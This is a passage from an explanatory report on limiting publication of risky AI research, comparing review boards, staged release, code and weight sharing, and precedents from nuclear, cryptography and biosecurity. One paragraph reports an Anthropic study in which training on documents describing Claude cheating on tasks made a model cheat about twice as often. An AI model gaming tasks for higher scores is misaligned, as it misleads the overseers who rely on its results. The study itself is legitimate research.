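5. Conferences and journals ask peer reviewers to assess how well authors have discussed the consequences.
6. A separate group with varied expertise reviews papers that may be too risky to publish in full.

Separating peer review from risk review protects honest authors. Peer reviewers assess the quality of the discussion, much as they check whether authors have dealt with earlier literature. If risk reviewers relied only on the dangers that authors listed, authors would learn to leave out the serious ones. The Partnership on AI admits that its proposals could still encourage authors to play down their contribution, because larger contributions call for more discussion. An account of possible misuse might also guide attackers, and a panel's approval could create false confidence.

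It also listed features that might put research in a higher risk category:

- It makes some activity vastly easier to carry out on a large scale.
- It affects vulnerable communities or involves protected characteristics.
- It is a significant advance in a contentious area.
- It departs radically from common AI designs.
- It makes it possible to imitate people or human abilities.
- It could be used against human rights, civil liberties or public institutions.

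H3 might have qualified as a departure from common designs. The induction-heads research that inspired it would probably have matched nothing on the list.

The researchers who played a review panel at the 2019 dinner raised more practical considerations. Leibowicz and colleagues report that the groups discussed imaginary breakthroughs in synthetic video, automatic detection of software flaws, and conversation and reading comprehension. Participants asked what resources misuse would require, whether it would come from institutions or individuals, and how far good uses could be separated from bad ones. They also considered how much warning defenders needed and whether a few central organisations could put defences in place. Several doubted that a company could keep a large project quiet, since a leak to the press might force the company to decide before it was ready.

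Wasil and colleagues designed a procedure for laboratories building very powerful AI. A Catastrophic Risk Review Board would include at least one person from each of the laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read a paper's abstract, skim the relevant parts and exempt it if it was clearly harmless. Otherwise they would read the whole paper and advise the laboratory's leaders to publish it, withhold it or remove certain details. A deadline of perhaps two weeks would prevent long delays.

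Wasil and colleagues expected the workload to be manageable, since OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022 and a board would probably send only three to ten decisions to full review. But sorting by abstract works best for results whose danger is obvious. The training method would be caught at once because its abstract would state the saving, whereas a paper on induction heads might well be exempt. Board members would also be employees, and might hesitate to oppose a paper that their leaders were eager to publish. Each laboratory could choose whether to make the board's decisions binding.

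The board would use a questionnaire that covers all three ways of judging a result. Researchers describe possible misuse, the effect on competition between laboratories, the benefits of publication and whether a more limited release would provide those benefits. In one exercise, they suppose that the release has caused a catastrophe and explain how it might have happened. If they can tell a reasonably plausible story, they should consider other ways to release the work. Wasil and colleagues warn that a questionnaire does little good if people fill it in as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

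They also propose "responsive release", in which researchers write up a risky result, prove its date with a digital timestamp and store it in an encrypted repository. The researchers publish it when another team publishes something sufficiently similar or, if they choose, after a fixed period. The physicist Robert Hooke did something similar when he published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could claim the discovery later. Someone would have to decide what counts as "sufficiently similar", and the original discoverers would probably have to share the credit.

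### Two reviews of the training method

Suppose two careful reviewers, Ruth and Omar, assess the invented laboratory's paper and disagree about whether it should be published. They do agree that a skilled team could use the method after reading the paper, that rediscovering it would take six months on average, and that the groups gaining most would be those that have plenty of chips but would not have found the method themselves.

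| Question | Ruth, who would publish | Omar, who would wait |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm? | Deliberate misuse, and the method makes no particular attack possible | Faster progress towards AI that nobody can control |
| Who gains? | Everyone by the same factor, so the leaders stay ahead | Groups that could not previously afford a powerful model |
| How much time would a twelve-month stage gain? | About five months, because others will publish | Twelve months, if every laboratory follows the same rule |
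| Does it help safety? | Yes, because safety researchers with small budgets could train larger models | Less than it helps capabilities, which would absorb most of the savings |

Published guidance doesn't settle the matter. Under Conjecture's list, the method would count as hazardous by default. The Partnership on AI expects more discussion of large contributions but less of work far from any application, such as a new technique for adjusting a model's weights. The training method is a large contribution and also far from any application. The Partnership also advises reporting computing use, but that figure would reveal the saving even if the laboratory left out the method.

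Evidence could narrow some of the disagreement. If a model that used to cost $90 million to train now costs $30 million, the reviewers could count how many organisations have a budget between those two figures. If there are only two, and both are careful, Omar has less reason to worry about new competitors. If there are thirty, Ruth's point that the leaders stay ahead is less reassuring. The reviewers could also ask safety researchers which experiments they would run with three times as much computing power. But they can't settle by counting whether faster progress is itself a harm, which is the main disagreement.

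They might still agree on responsive release with a limit of twelve months. If Ruth is right that others will soon publish the method, the laboratory will not have to wait long. If nobody publishes it, Omar gets the longer delay he wants. The arrangement works less well if a rival finds the method and keeps it secret, because the laboratory would keep waiting even though its main competitor already had the result.

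## Which information should be covered

Besides a paper, a laboratory may have code, a trained model, training data, notes on failed experiments, test results and a cost figure, and its staff talk to people. Some of this could still reveal the method if a limited-sharing stage covers only the paper, but covering everything would deny outsiders a good deal of material that never posed a danger.

### Papers and code

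A paper gives readers the idea and usually enough detail to try it. It leaks easily because anyone who has read it can explain the main point from memory. Code saves people more work, since they can run it without fully understanding it, but it is harder to leak because someone has to copy the files.

Krakovna argued in 2016 that papers and data are more essential to research than code and less dangerous to share, because it is hard to reconstruct the code from them. This is hard because researchers tune a neural network's settings by trial and error, and a method can give different results on different computer systems. She was thinking of code for an AI with human-level general abilities, which anyone with enough computing power could run.

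She didn't want laboratories to keep all their code private either, since researchers need to share some of it to get recognition and let others replicate their results. As a compromise, she proposed publishing the code that defines the system's objective and withholding the code that trains it, so that outsiders could check the objective without being able to build the system. This suits current language models less well, because much of their objective comes from their data and from people's ratings of their answers, which the code wouldn't show.

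Krakovna's argument suggests that the invented laboratory should publish its paper and hold back the code. But the saving comes from the idea in the paper, so withholding the code helps only until rivals write their own. Skilled people could often do that before AI agents existed. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. Some of the other attempts may have failed because the published results were wrong.

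AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, might make it much easier to turn a paper into working code. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four agents on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They chose one result from each paper in advance, using the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the main claim, and set a limit on computing time. When a paper came with code, data and weights, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate was 27% for papers without weights and 15% for papers without code.

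Missing code therefore seems to be a serious obstacle, at least for these agents. But the three groups contained different papers, and authors who release no code may also describe their methods less clearly. The test also left out the strongest closed models. Many of the failures look like carelessness. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, and the most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The stronger agents already made that mistake less often.

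Other tests are harder to apply to a new result. In *PaperBench* (2025), the best agent averaged 21% for rebuilding papers from scratch, below the human baseline. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes twelve runs on four papers published between 2016 and 2023. The agents may have learned about those methods in training, whereas a paper in a limited-sharing stage would be new to them.

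*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test closer to the invented laboratory's case. Owen and Bye took a recent paper describing a technique that lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Two agents that had never seen that paper tried to invent an equally good technique, each with 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The better one achieved 15% of the original technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and the other achieved no real improvement.

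Owen and Bye then tested models with prior knowledge of the paper. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised the paper and rebuilt part of the technique, scored highest. But no agent matched the original result, including one that had the paper's full text.

Agents do even worse without a paper to follow. In another test, they received two unpublished research questions and did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgement among what agents lack.

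Krakovna's argument therefore still holds, but it is weaker. Holding back the code still slows down someone who relies on agents, though probably by less with each new generation of models. It never gave much protection against a rival company with skilled engineers, so the paper matters most to someone worried about a race between leading laboratories. Someone worried about misuse by unskilled people has more reason to restrict the code.

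Outsiders also lose more than they used to when researchers withhold code, because with the code they could now check far more published work than before. Agents can rerun released code so reliably that one benchmark for this task no longer distinguishes between the best models. In a small randomised experiment, people working with an agent reproduced published computations about twice as fast as people working alone.

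### Weights and training data

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, without knowing how the developer trained it. But nobody can memorise weights, and a company can encrypt the files and control who opens them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such measures for saved copies of Astra. OpenAI had judged that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

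If a developer withholds a model's weights, outsiders cannot study its internal workings. They can still ask it questions if the developer sells access, which is enough for many tests, though the developer can refuse a customer. Outsiders can sometimes replace a small model by training a new one from the published code, but few could afford to do that with a large model.

Training data lets a recipient build a similar model. The files can be as large as model weights, but a useful recipe for collecting or generating data may fit in a sentence. When developers don't release their data, outsiders find it hard to tell whether a model was trained on the questions in a test, and they can't check the data for private or dangerous material.

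Krakovna grouped data with papers as relatively safe to share. That is reasonable for ordinary collections of text or pictures, but much less so for data chosen to make a model better at handling viruses. A rule that treats all data alike will therefore be too strict for most datasets or too lenient for a few.

### What researchers thought in 2019

The autumn 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues asked about several of these materials. The 524 researchers who replied were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities (80% compared with 68%), and their work had been cited less.

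The survey defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication whenever the work had some chance of causing harm. The lead and senior authors would take part in a discussion of at least an hour, which could lead to a real decision, such as leaving out part of the research. Respondents were to take into account the resources this would require, including researchers' time. 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that institutions should conduct such reviews. People who knew more about AI safety, or gave it a higher priority, were more likely to agree.

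Most of the supporters were therefore lukewarm, and the survey didn't ask whether they would accept a delay for every paper.

Each survey respondent answered questions about sharing three of seven kinds of material, choosing from six answers that ranged from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Respondents thought researchers should almost always share their results and both outlines and detailed descriptions of their methods. They wanted to encourage the sharing of code, training data and trained models without requiring it. Answers from people in universities and industry did not differ significantly.

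These opinions predate ChatGPT and most of the models that now cause concern. More recently, Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI classifier to sort 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025 by what their authors had released. They found that 33% had code, data and weights available, 44% had code and data but no weights, and 13% had no code. The rest either relied on material that outsiders couldn't get or contained no experiments. Researchers had therefore released code for about three-quarters of the papers, a practice the earlier respondents had only wanted to encourage.

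### Evaluation results

Evaluation results show what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. An attacker could use them to choose a model or a method of attack. The main finding often fits in a sentence, so it leaks easily. However, outsiders need the details to judge a company's claim that its model is safe.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, has proposed rules for sharing the results of tests that measure whether a model could help someone create or use a biological weapon. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information into three tiers.

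| Tier | Who may see it | Information that normally belongs there | Information that may move, depending on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, outline of methods, participants' background, limitations, full methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed test methods | Full accounts of possible attacks, detailed interpretation of results, techniques for getting more out of the model |
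| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Training data, private test datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

The tiers are deliberately cautious, and information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe. Some boundaries are disputed. For example, many experts wanted to publish the techniques for getting more capability out of a model, since other researchers need them to reproduce a test, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier.

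The Forum gives an example of a time limit for only one item. It suggests sharing a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as twelve months. Most of the other restricted information could stay restricted indefinitely.

Exceptions for particular results could also reveal what they are meant to hide. Reports normally name the model tested, but the Forum advises leaving out the name if the results reveal a weakness that would greatly increase biological risk. Readers who know this rule will suspect such a weakness whenever a report doesn't name the model. The advice is also unclear about models already on the market. In one place the Forum says to name them so that outside experts can help with the problem, and in another it says not to publish such a weakness.

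Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the researchers may instead publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a reasonable way to prevent misuse, but it gives the public the least evidence about the most dangerous models. Government agencies and other trusted readers therefore have to do the checking that the public can't.

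Evaluation reports may also influence future AI models, which learn from text on the internet. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents saying that its model Claude often cheats on tasks to get a higher score. The largest model they studied then cheated about twice as often. This finding is a weak reason for secrecy, because the experiment used up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a few authors could write about one danger. Anthropic's usual later training also removed the effect.

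### Progress figures and the news that something works

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on openness, as Krakovna summarises it, separates technical information, such as research papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as a developer's goals, its forecasts and the membership of its ethics board. Bostrom thought openness about strategy was probably beneficial in both the short and the long term. He thought technical openness was good in the short term but could later do harm by intensifying a race between developers.

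Figures on a laboratory's progress are mostly strategic information. Rivals can learn from them how far ahead or behind they are, but not what to do about it. The figures are also easy to leak, because a person can remember a single number. When laboratories keep them private, governments and forecasters have less warning of coming advances.

A progress figure can still contain a technical hint. If the invented laboratory announced its saving and rivals found the method in an average of three months instead of six, a twelve-month stage would gain about three months instead of five.

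In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that companies usually keep to themselves. They concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The measure, log-perplexity, shows how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't trained on. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

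log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's own code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Its average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice between 2.1 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5.

OpenAI acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but decided that the urgent need for shared safety measures mattered more. It expects further major capabilities to appear at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. It therefore proposed that developers agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not go past each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Companies can't agree on such limits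 without knowing how far along the others are.

Rivals probably gained little that would help them build a better model, because OpenAI revealed the scores but not how it achieved them. However, the figures show that pretraining improved steeply in 2026, which could encourage rivals to invest more in it. OpenAI attributed most of that improvement to long-running research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

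The safety benefit is less certain. Log-perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare, because each company uses its own test data and may divide text into tokens differently. The scores also miss most of what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the company's models learned to reason through much harder problems. A limit based on log-perplexity alone would have missed much of this progress. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and small improvements near that floor could bring large gains in ability.

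Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores could be compared because Microsoft divides text the same way OpenAI does and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Other companies couldn't make the same comparison unless OpenAI gave them the data too. If OpenAI published the data, companies might train future models on it, which would make the scores meaningless. Sharing within a limited group may therefore suit test data better than full publication.

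The same month, Anthropic cut from METR's report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. By early December, Anthropic had not published equivalent figures. It was in the quiet period after its stock market listing, when new disclosures can create legal problems, so laws protecting investors may affect how quickly companies can share safety information.

### Notes, conversations and the case for opening almost everything

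Experiment notes can give a rival useful information that a finished paper leaves out. Suppose a laboratory tried forty versions of its method and only one worked. The paper would describe that version, but someone with the notes could also avoid the thirty-nine failures when trying to improve the method.

Information shared in conversation is the hardest to control. It leaves no file to encrypt, and employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them. A conference can refuse a paper but can't review private conversations, so a rule covering them has to operate inside each laboratory, as Conjecture's does. Such a rule also deprives researchers of outside criticism when an idea is new and easiest to change.

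A group planning for an agreement between the United States and China drew a different conclusion in 2026. It thought that protecting algorithms completely was extremely difficult, and preferred to publish almost everything. Its proposal, called total research transparency, develops the openness that Cotra favours into a detailed plan. Companies would keep their data centres, but the two governments would monitor the sites where AI research takes place. Information at those sites would go into three databases:

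- A closed database would hold the weights, the models' internal calculations, some datasets and some training settings. No human could view it directly.
- An internal database would hold everything else, including code, instructions to AI systems and the systems' written reasoning. Outsiders could request material from it.
- A public database would record everything that entered or left the site.

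Members of the public could also buy computing time at the sites and run experiments on unfinished models.

Outgoing information would be limited to about one megabyte per second, mainly to stop anyone from stealing the weights. At that rate, a one-megabyte paper would take a second to send, while a model the size of Kimi K3, at about 1.56 terabytes, would take about 18 days even if a thief had the whole connection. That is not very long, but the public database would keep a copy of everything sent, so the thief would also have to disguise the weights throughout.

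The planners compared this proposal with two more secretive ones. They estimated how much progress in algorithms would leak to outsiders under each.

| Arrangement | What may leave the research site | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all research information, but not the weights or some of the data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports with some details removed, weights going to other secure sites, and researchers | 47% |
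| Algorithmic security | Weights going to other secure sites, while researchers and auditors stay inside | 14% |

The figures are very rough estimates by people who say they are not security experts. The estimate for total transparency is below 100% because some progress comes from better datasets, which would partly stay closed. Removing details from reports reduces the leakage by only 20 percentage points, mainly because researchers would still remember the algorithms when they went home. To reduce leakage to 14%, the sites would have to stop researchers from leaving or communicating with anyone outside.

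Nobody would accept such conditions for ordinary AI research. If the estimates are roughly right, a large share of new algorithms would leak during a limited-sharing stage that lets researchers lead normal lives, and an ordinary laboratory would probably leak more than a guarded site. But the planners didn't say over what period the leaks would happen. A one-year stage could still be useful if most of them came later.

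They preferred openness mainly because they expected it to lead to better decisions by governments and companies. With less openness, officials would depend on advice from experts at the companies they were regulating, because few others would have seen the evidence. If the research were public, independent researchers could challenge a company's safety argument, and courts and legislatures could see how officials had applied the rules. Many more safety researchers could also work with the latest models.

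The planners also wanted to make it harder for anyone to abuse power. A company or government would find it difficult to secretly train a model to serve its own interests if outsiders could inspect the training records. Openness would also help companies in other countries catch up, so that no single group controlled the best AI.

Another argument is that required sharing reduces the incentive to make discoveries, because a company that must immediately share a new algorithm gains little advantage over its rivals by finding it. For example, developers might be less tempted to build models that reason in a form humans can't read, since competitors would see the attempt and share any benefit. Under such a requirement, the invented laboratory might never have looked for its cheaper training method, an outcome Omar would welcome more than Ruth would.

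The planners accepted that secret projects would obtain more algorithms this way. Their main answer was to have the two governments limit the development of new algorithms. They also worried that companies might avoid potentially embarrassing safety research if they could not hide the results. They expected opposition from the leading companies and much of the US government.

Like Cotra's argument, the plan depends on the agreement. If governments limit new algorithms and monitor the computers, poor regulation may well be a greater danger than secret projects, as the planners believed. But the plan's choice of what to keep closed is useful even without an agreement. Weights and large datasets are the easiest things to guard because nobody can memorize them.

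### The training method, part by part

The invented laboratory's decision looks different when each kind of information has its own row.

| Information | What a rival could do with it | How it could leak | What outsiders lose if it stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Rebuild the method, with skilled staff or agents | A reader explains the idea | The chance to examine and extend the method |
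| Code | Use the method almost immediately | Someone copies the files | A quick way to check the saving |
| Weights | Run and alter the finished model | Someone steals a large file | Independent study of the model |
| Training data | Train a similar model, but at the usual cost | Someone copies the data or describes how to make it | A check on what the model has already seen |
| Notes and conversations | Avoid failed versions and improve the method faster | Staff talk or change jobs | Knowledge of what failed, and a chance to criticise early ideas |
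| Safety test results | Learn what the model can do and where it is weak | Someone repeats the main finding | Evidence for the laboratory's safety claims |
| Training cost | Work out how far ahead the laboratory is | Someone remembers the number | A basis for forecasts |
| News that the method works | Start looking for it | A rumour spreads | Warning that training will become cheaper |

The paper, code, notes and conversations all contain the method, so a laboratory that wants to keep the method private has to restrict all four for the same period. If it publishes the paper, it should usually publish the code too, because leading rivals could write their own, while smaller groups would struggle to check the result without it.

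The weights need a separate decision from the training method. The laboratory could release the weights without explaining the method, which would let outsiders study the model. That might be reasonable for a small model with no dangerous abilities. For a powerful one, keeping the method secret would not stop people from misusing the model once they had downloaded it.

The laboratory could give its training cost to a government testing institute in confidence and publish the figure when the paper comes out, so that the figure doesn't set off a search for the method. It could publish the safety test results sooner. Most of what the Frontier Model Forum would make public doesn't reveal how a developer trained its model, though the laboratory would have to leave out how much computing power it used.

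## Rules used in nuclear physics, cryptography, biology and software security

Nuclear physicists, cryptographers, biologists and software security researchers have also found things they were afraid to publish, and each field has tried a version of one of the rules now proposed for AI.

### The physicists' silence

Early in 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it, releasing a great deal of energy. If each split, or fission, also released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on that question before anyone had settled it, and in February he suggested this in a letter to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. In March, Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's groups at Columbia University found the extra neutrons and asked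 the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

Joliot-Curie's team published the same finding in *Nature* that month. Joliot-Curie declined to join the agreement, and in April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The Columbia physicists then let their own papers appear. Only a handful of groups were involved, yet one refusal ended the arrangement, which is consistent with the unilateralist's curse.

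A second attempt in 1940 worked better because it went through the journals. Europe was at war, and British scientists complained when two Americans described the first element heavier than uranium in *Physical Review*. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded editors to send papers on fission to a committee of the National Research Council, which advised them on what to hold back. The journals recorded when each paper arrived so that scientists could still claim their discoveries. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted reports on plutonium in 1941, and *Physical Review* printed them in 1946.

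Graphite research is the best candidate for a case where withholding a result helped. Fermi's group found in 1940 that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and kept the measurement private. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and measured higher absorption, and the German project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. A published American figure might have exposed the mistake. But at least one German physicist had already noticed the problem of impurities, and the German army thought heavy water would be cheaper than purer graphite, so withholding the figure may have mattered less than it seems.

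Withholding papers on fission also gave the Soviet Union a clue to the secret research. Early in 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, was serving in the air force when he looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh. He noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that they were working on it in secret. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so it is hard to know how much his letter added.

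Because the committee reviewed all fission papers, Flerov could tell that fission was important but not which result mattered most. To hide the importance of fission, physicists would also have had to hold back papers on unrelated subjects such as acoustics and crystals. An AI rule that covered only training efficiency would similarly reveal that the subject was important. It would also be harder to enforce, because Breit needed only a few editors to cooperate, while AI researchers can post papers on their own websites.

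### Secret from birth

After the war the United States turned the restriction into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called "restricted data". It covers information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them and using that material for power, unless the government has decided to release it. Even a physicist who works out part of a bomb design alone, without seeing a government document, has produced restricted data. People therefore call such information "born secret".

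This is a general rule for one subject, and officials decide case by case what to release. They have released a lot, including much of the science of civilian reactors in the 1950s. But the rule sets no deadline for these decisions, so anything officials haven't decided on stays secret.

Many lawyers doubt that the "born secret" rule is constitutional when the government uses it against private citizens. American courts very rarely forbid a publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. The main test of the rule came in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive* over its article on the hydrogen bomb. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, mainly because he thought a mistaken ruling against the government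 might contribute to a nuclear war. While the magazine was appealing, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and no higher court ever decided whether the rule was constitutional.

The lawsuit also revealed that officials had mistakenly declassified reports containing important hydrogen bomb information. A researcher helping the defence found them on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Even so, the government has continued to use the rule. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

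Anyone who learned the secret of a bomb's design still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either took enormous factories. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. In AI, the corresponding obstacle is getting enough chips, and the invented laboratory's method makes that obstacle smaller. An American "born secret" rule for AI would also immediately raise the free-speech problem, because most of the people it restricted would be private citizens.

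### The cryptographers' voluntary review

Cryptography, the study of codes, was largely a government subject until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Three researchers at MIT devised a practical version, RSA, the following year. This work worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the engineering society IEEE, warning that presenting such work at international meetings might break the law on exporting weapons. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, then withdrew them after protests.

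The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, proposed a compromise, and the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group to work one out. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. Researchers would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes or a delay. Authors who disagreed could take the matter to an advisory committee, and they would remain free to publish. One member of the group, George Davida, dissented. He was a computer scientist who had received one of the secrecy orders, and he thought even voluntary restraint was unnecessary.

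The scheme was a mild form of case-by-case judgement. Some researchers took part, the agency objected to few papers, and the practice faded as the field grew. One objection concerned a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. His employer, Xerox, submitted the paper, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed, but one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet in 1989.

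The US government also controlled exports of encryption software, and treated code more strictly than print. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which readers abroad could scan and turn back into a program. The government relaxed most of these controls in 2000. A rule for AI that covered code but not papers would encourage workarounds like the PGP book.

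The NSA was also an odd choice of judge, because it had much more reason to notice the harm from public cryptography than to look for the benefits. Public cryptography made the agency's job of reading foreign messages harder, but it also came to protect bank payments and most internet traffic.

Cryptography has a few measurements of how long rediscovery took, which AI lacks. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician working for British intelligence, found the equivalent of RSA in 1973, about four years before the MIT group. IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, by 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academics published it around 1990, about sixteen years later. Because rediscovery times differed this much within one field and at nearly the same time, a laboratory that relied on an average could be wrong by a decade about any particular result.

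### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board to review them. In December the board advised the journals to publish the main findings but leave out methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work.

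The board wanted the missing details to go to health officials and scientists with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a system for sharing them. Someone would have had to choose the recipients in many countries and hold them to their promises. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that such a system would be difficult to set up quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

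The board met again in March and reversed its advice. It supported Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised papers were clearer about the risks. Fouchier explained, for instance, that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Members also thought that knowing the mutations could help people watching for dangerous strains in the wild. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about ten months after submission.

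The danger here was easy to spot, far easier than in Anthropic's induction-heads research, but the experts still disagreed about what to do. They also started late, after the experiments were over, Fouchier had described his at a conference, and many people had read the manuscripts. The board had originally wanted a limited-sharing stage, but the plan failed largely because no trusted group was ready to receive the details.

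### Judging experiments before they start

Later American policies put more weight on the proposed experiment than on the finished paper. The current one, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving it, if serious harm to society could follow. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson reads this as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. A project that only might lead to such an outcome can still get funding once an independent body confirms that the ban doesn't cover it. The body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days.

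Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents and kinds of experiment. The new policy focuses on what an experiment could produce. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* explains that institutions receiving federal money for life sciences must assess all their projects in the field, including those that raise no suspicion. Every project is therefore assessed, but restrictions are decided case by case. Researchers make and sign the first judgement. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless, and a deliberately false declaration can lead to a loss of federal funding for up to five years.

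Under an AI version of such a rule, the hypothetical laboratory would have been asked to declare, before starting, whether it was looking for a way to use much less computing power. That question is easy to answer honestly, whereas "Could this advance capabilities?" would be much harder because most AI researchers would have to say yes.

In biology, even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research is too vague and could make the rules more confusing, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's categories are so broad that they could hold back work on infectious disease, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported.

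The policy barely covers publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky manuscripts but leaves the decision to them. It also mostly exempts research done purely on computers, including software for designing new biological agents.

### Protein designs under tiered access

Research done only on computers can still reveal a weakness that someone could exploit. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order against known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign toxins and other proteins of concern, changing their sequences in ways that might still leave the proteins working. Thousands of the new versions got past the software. The team made none of the proteins.

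The team kept the problem quiet while it was being fixed. It worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the software and develop patches, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page by co-author Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A companion report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, explains that the team concentrated on DNA orders because a digital design can do no physical harm until someone turns it into DNA, so one repair at that point protects against many designs.

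*Science* then published the paper without the sensitive data and code. IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, holds the withheld material under tiered access. It checks who is asking and why, and sets stricter conditions for the more hazardous material. The agreement allows the material to be made public when appropriate, and allows another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

This arrangement is close to what the advisory board wanted for the bird flu papers but couldn't get. An organisation vets readers, and the public can still read about the problem and the fix. The protection is limited because other people could use similar design tools to generate their own dangerous versions. AI researchers could copy the arrangement for a dataset or a program that finds weaknesses. It would be less useful for the invented laboratory, whose sensitive information is the main idea of its paper.

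### Ninety days for every flaw

Of the four fields, software security comes closest to a general rule that limits sharing for a fixed period. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, reports each flaw to the software's maker and sets a deadline, usually 90 days away, that doesn't depend on how serious the flaw is. Until then, only the maker and a few people at Google have the details.

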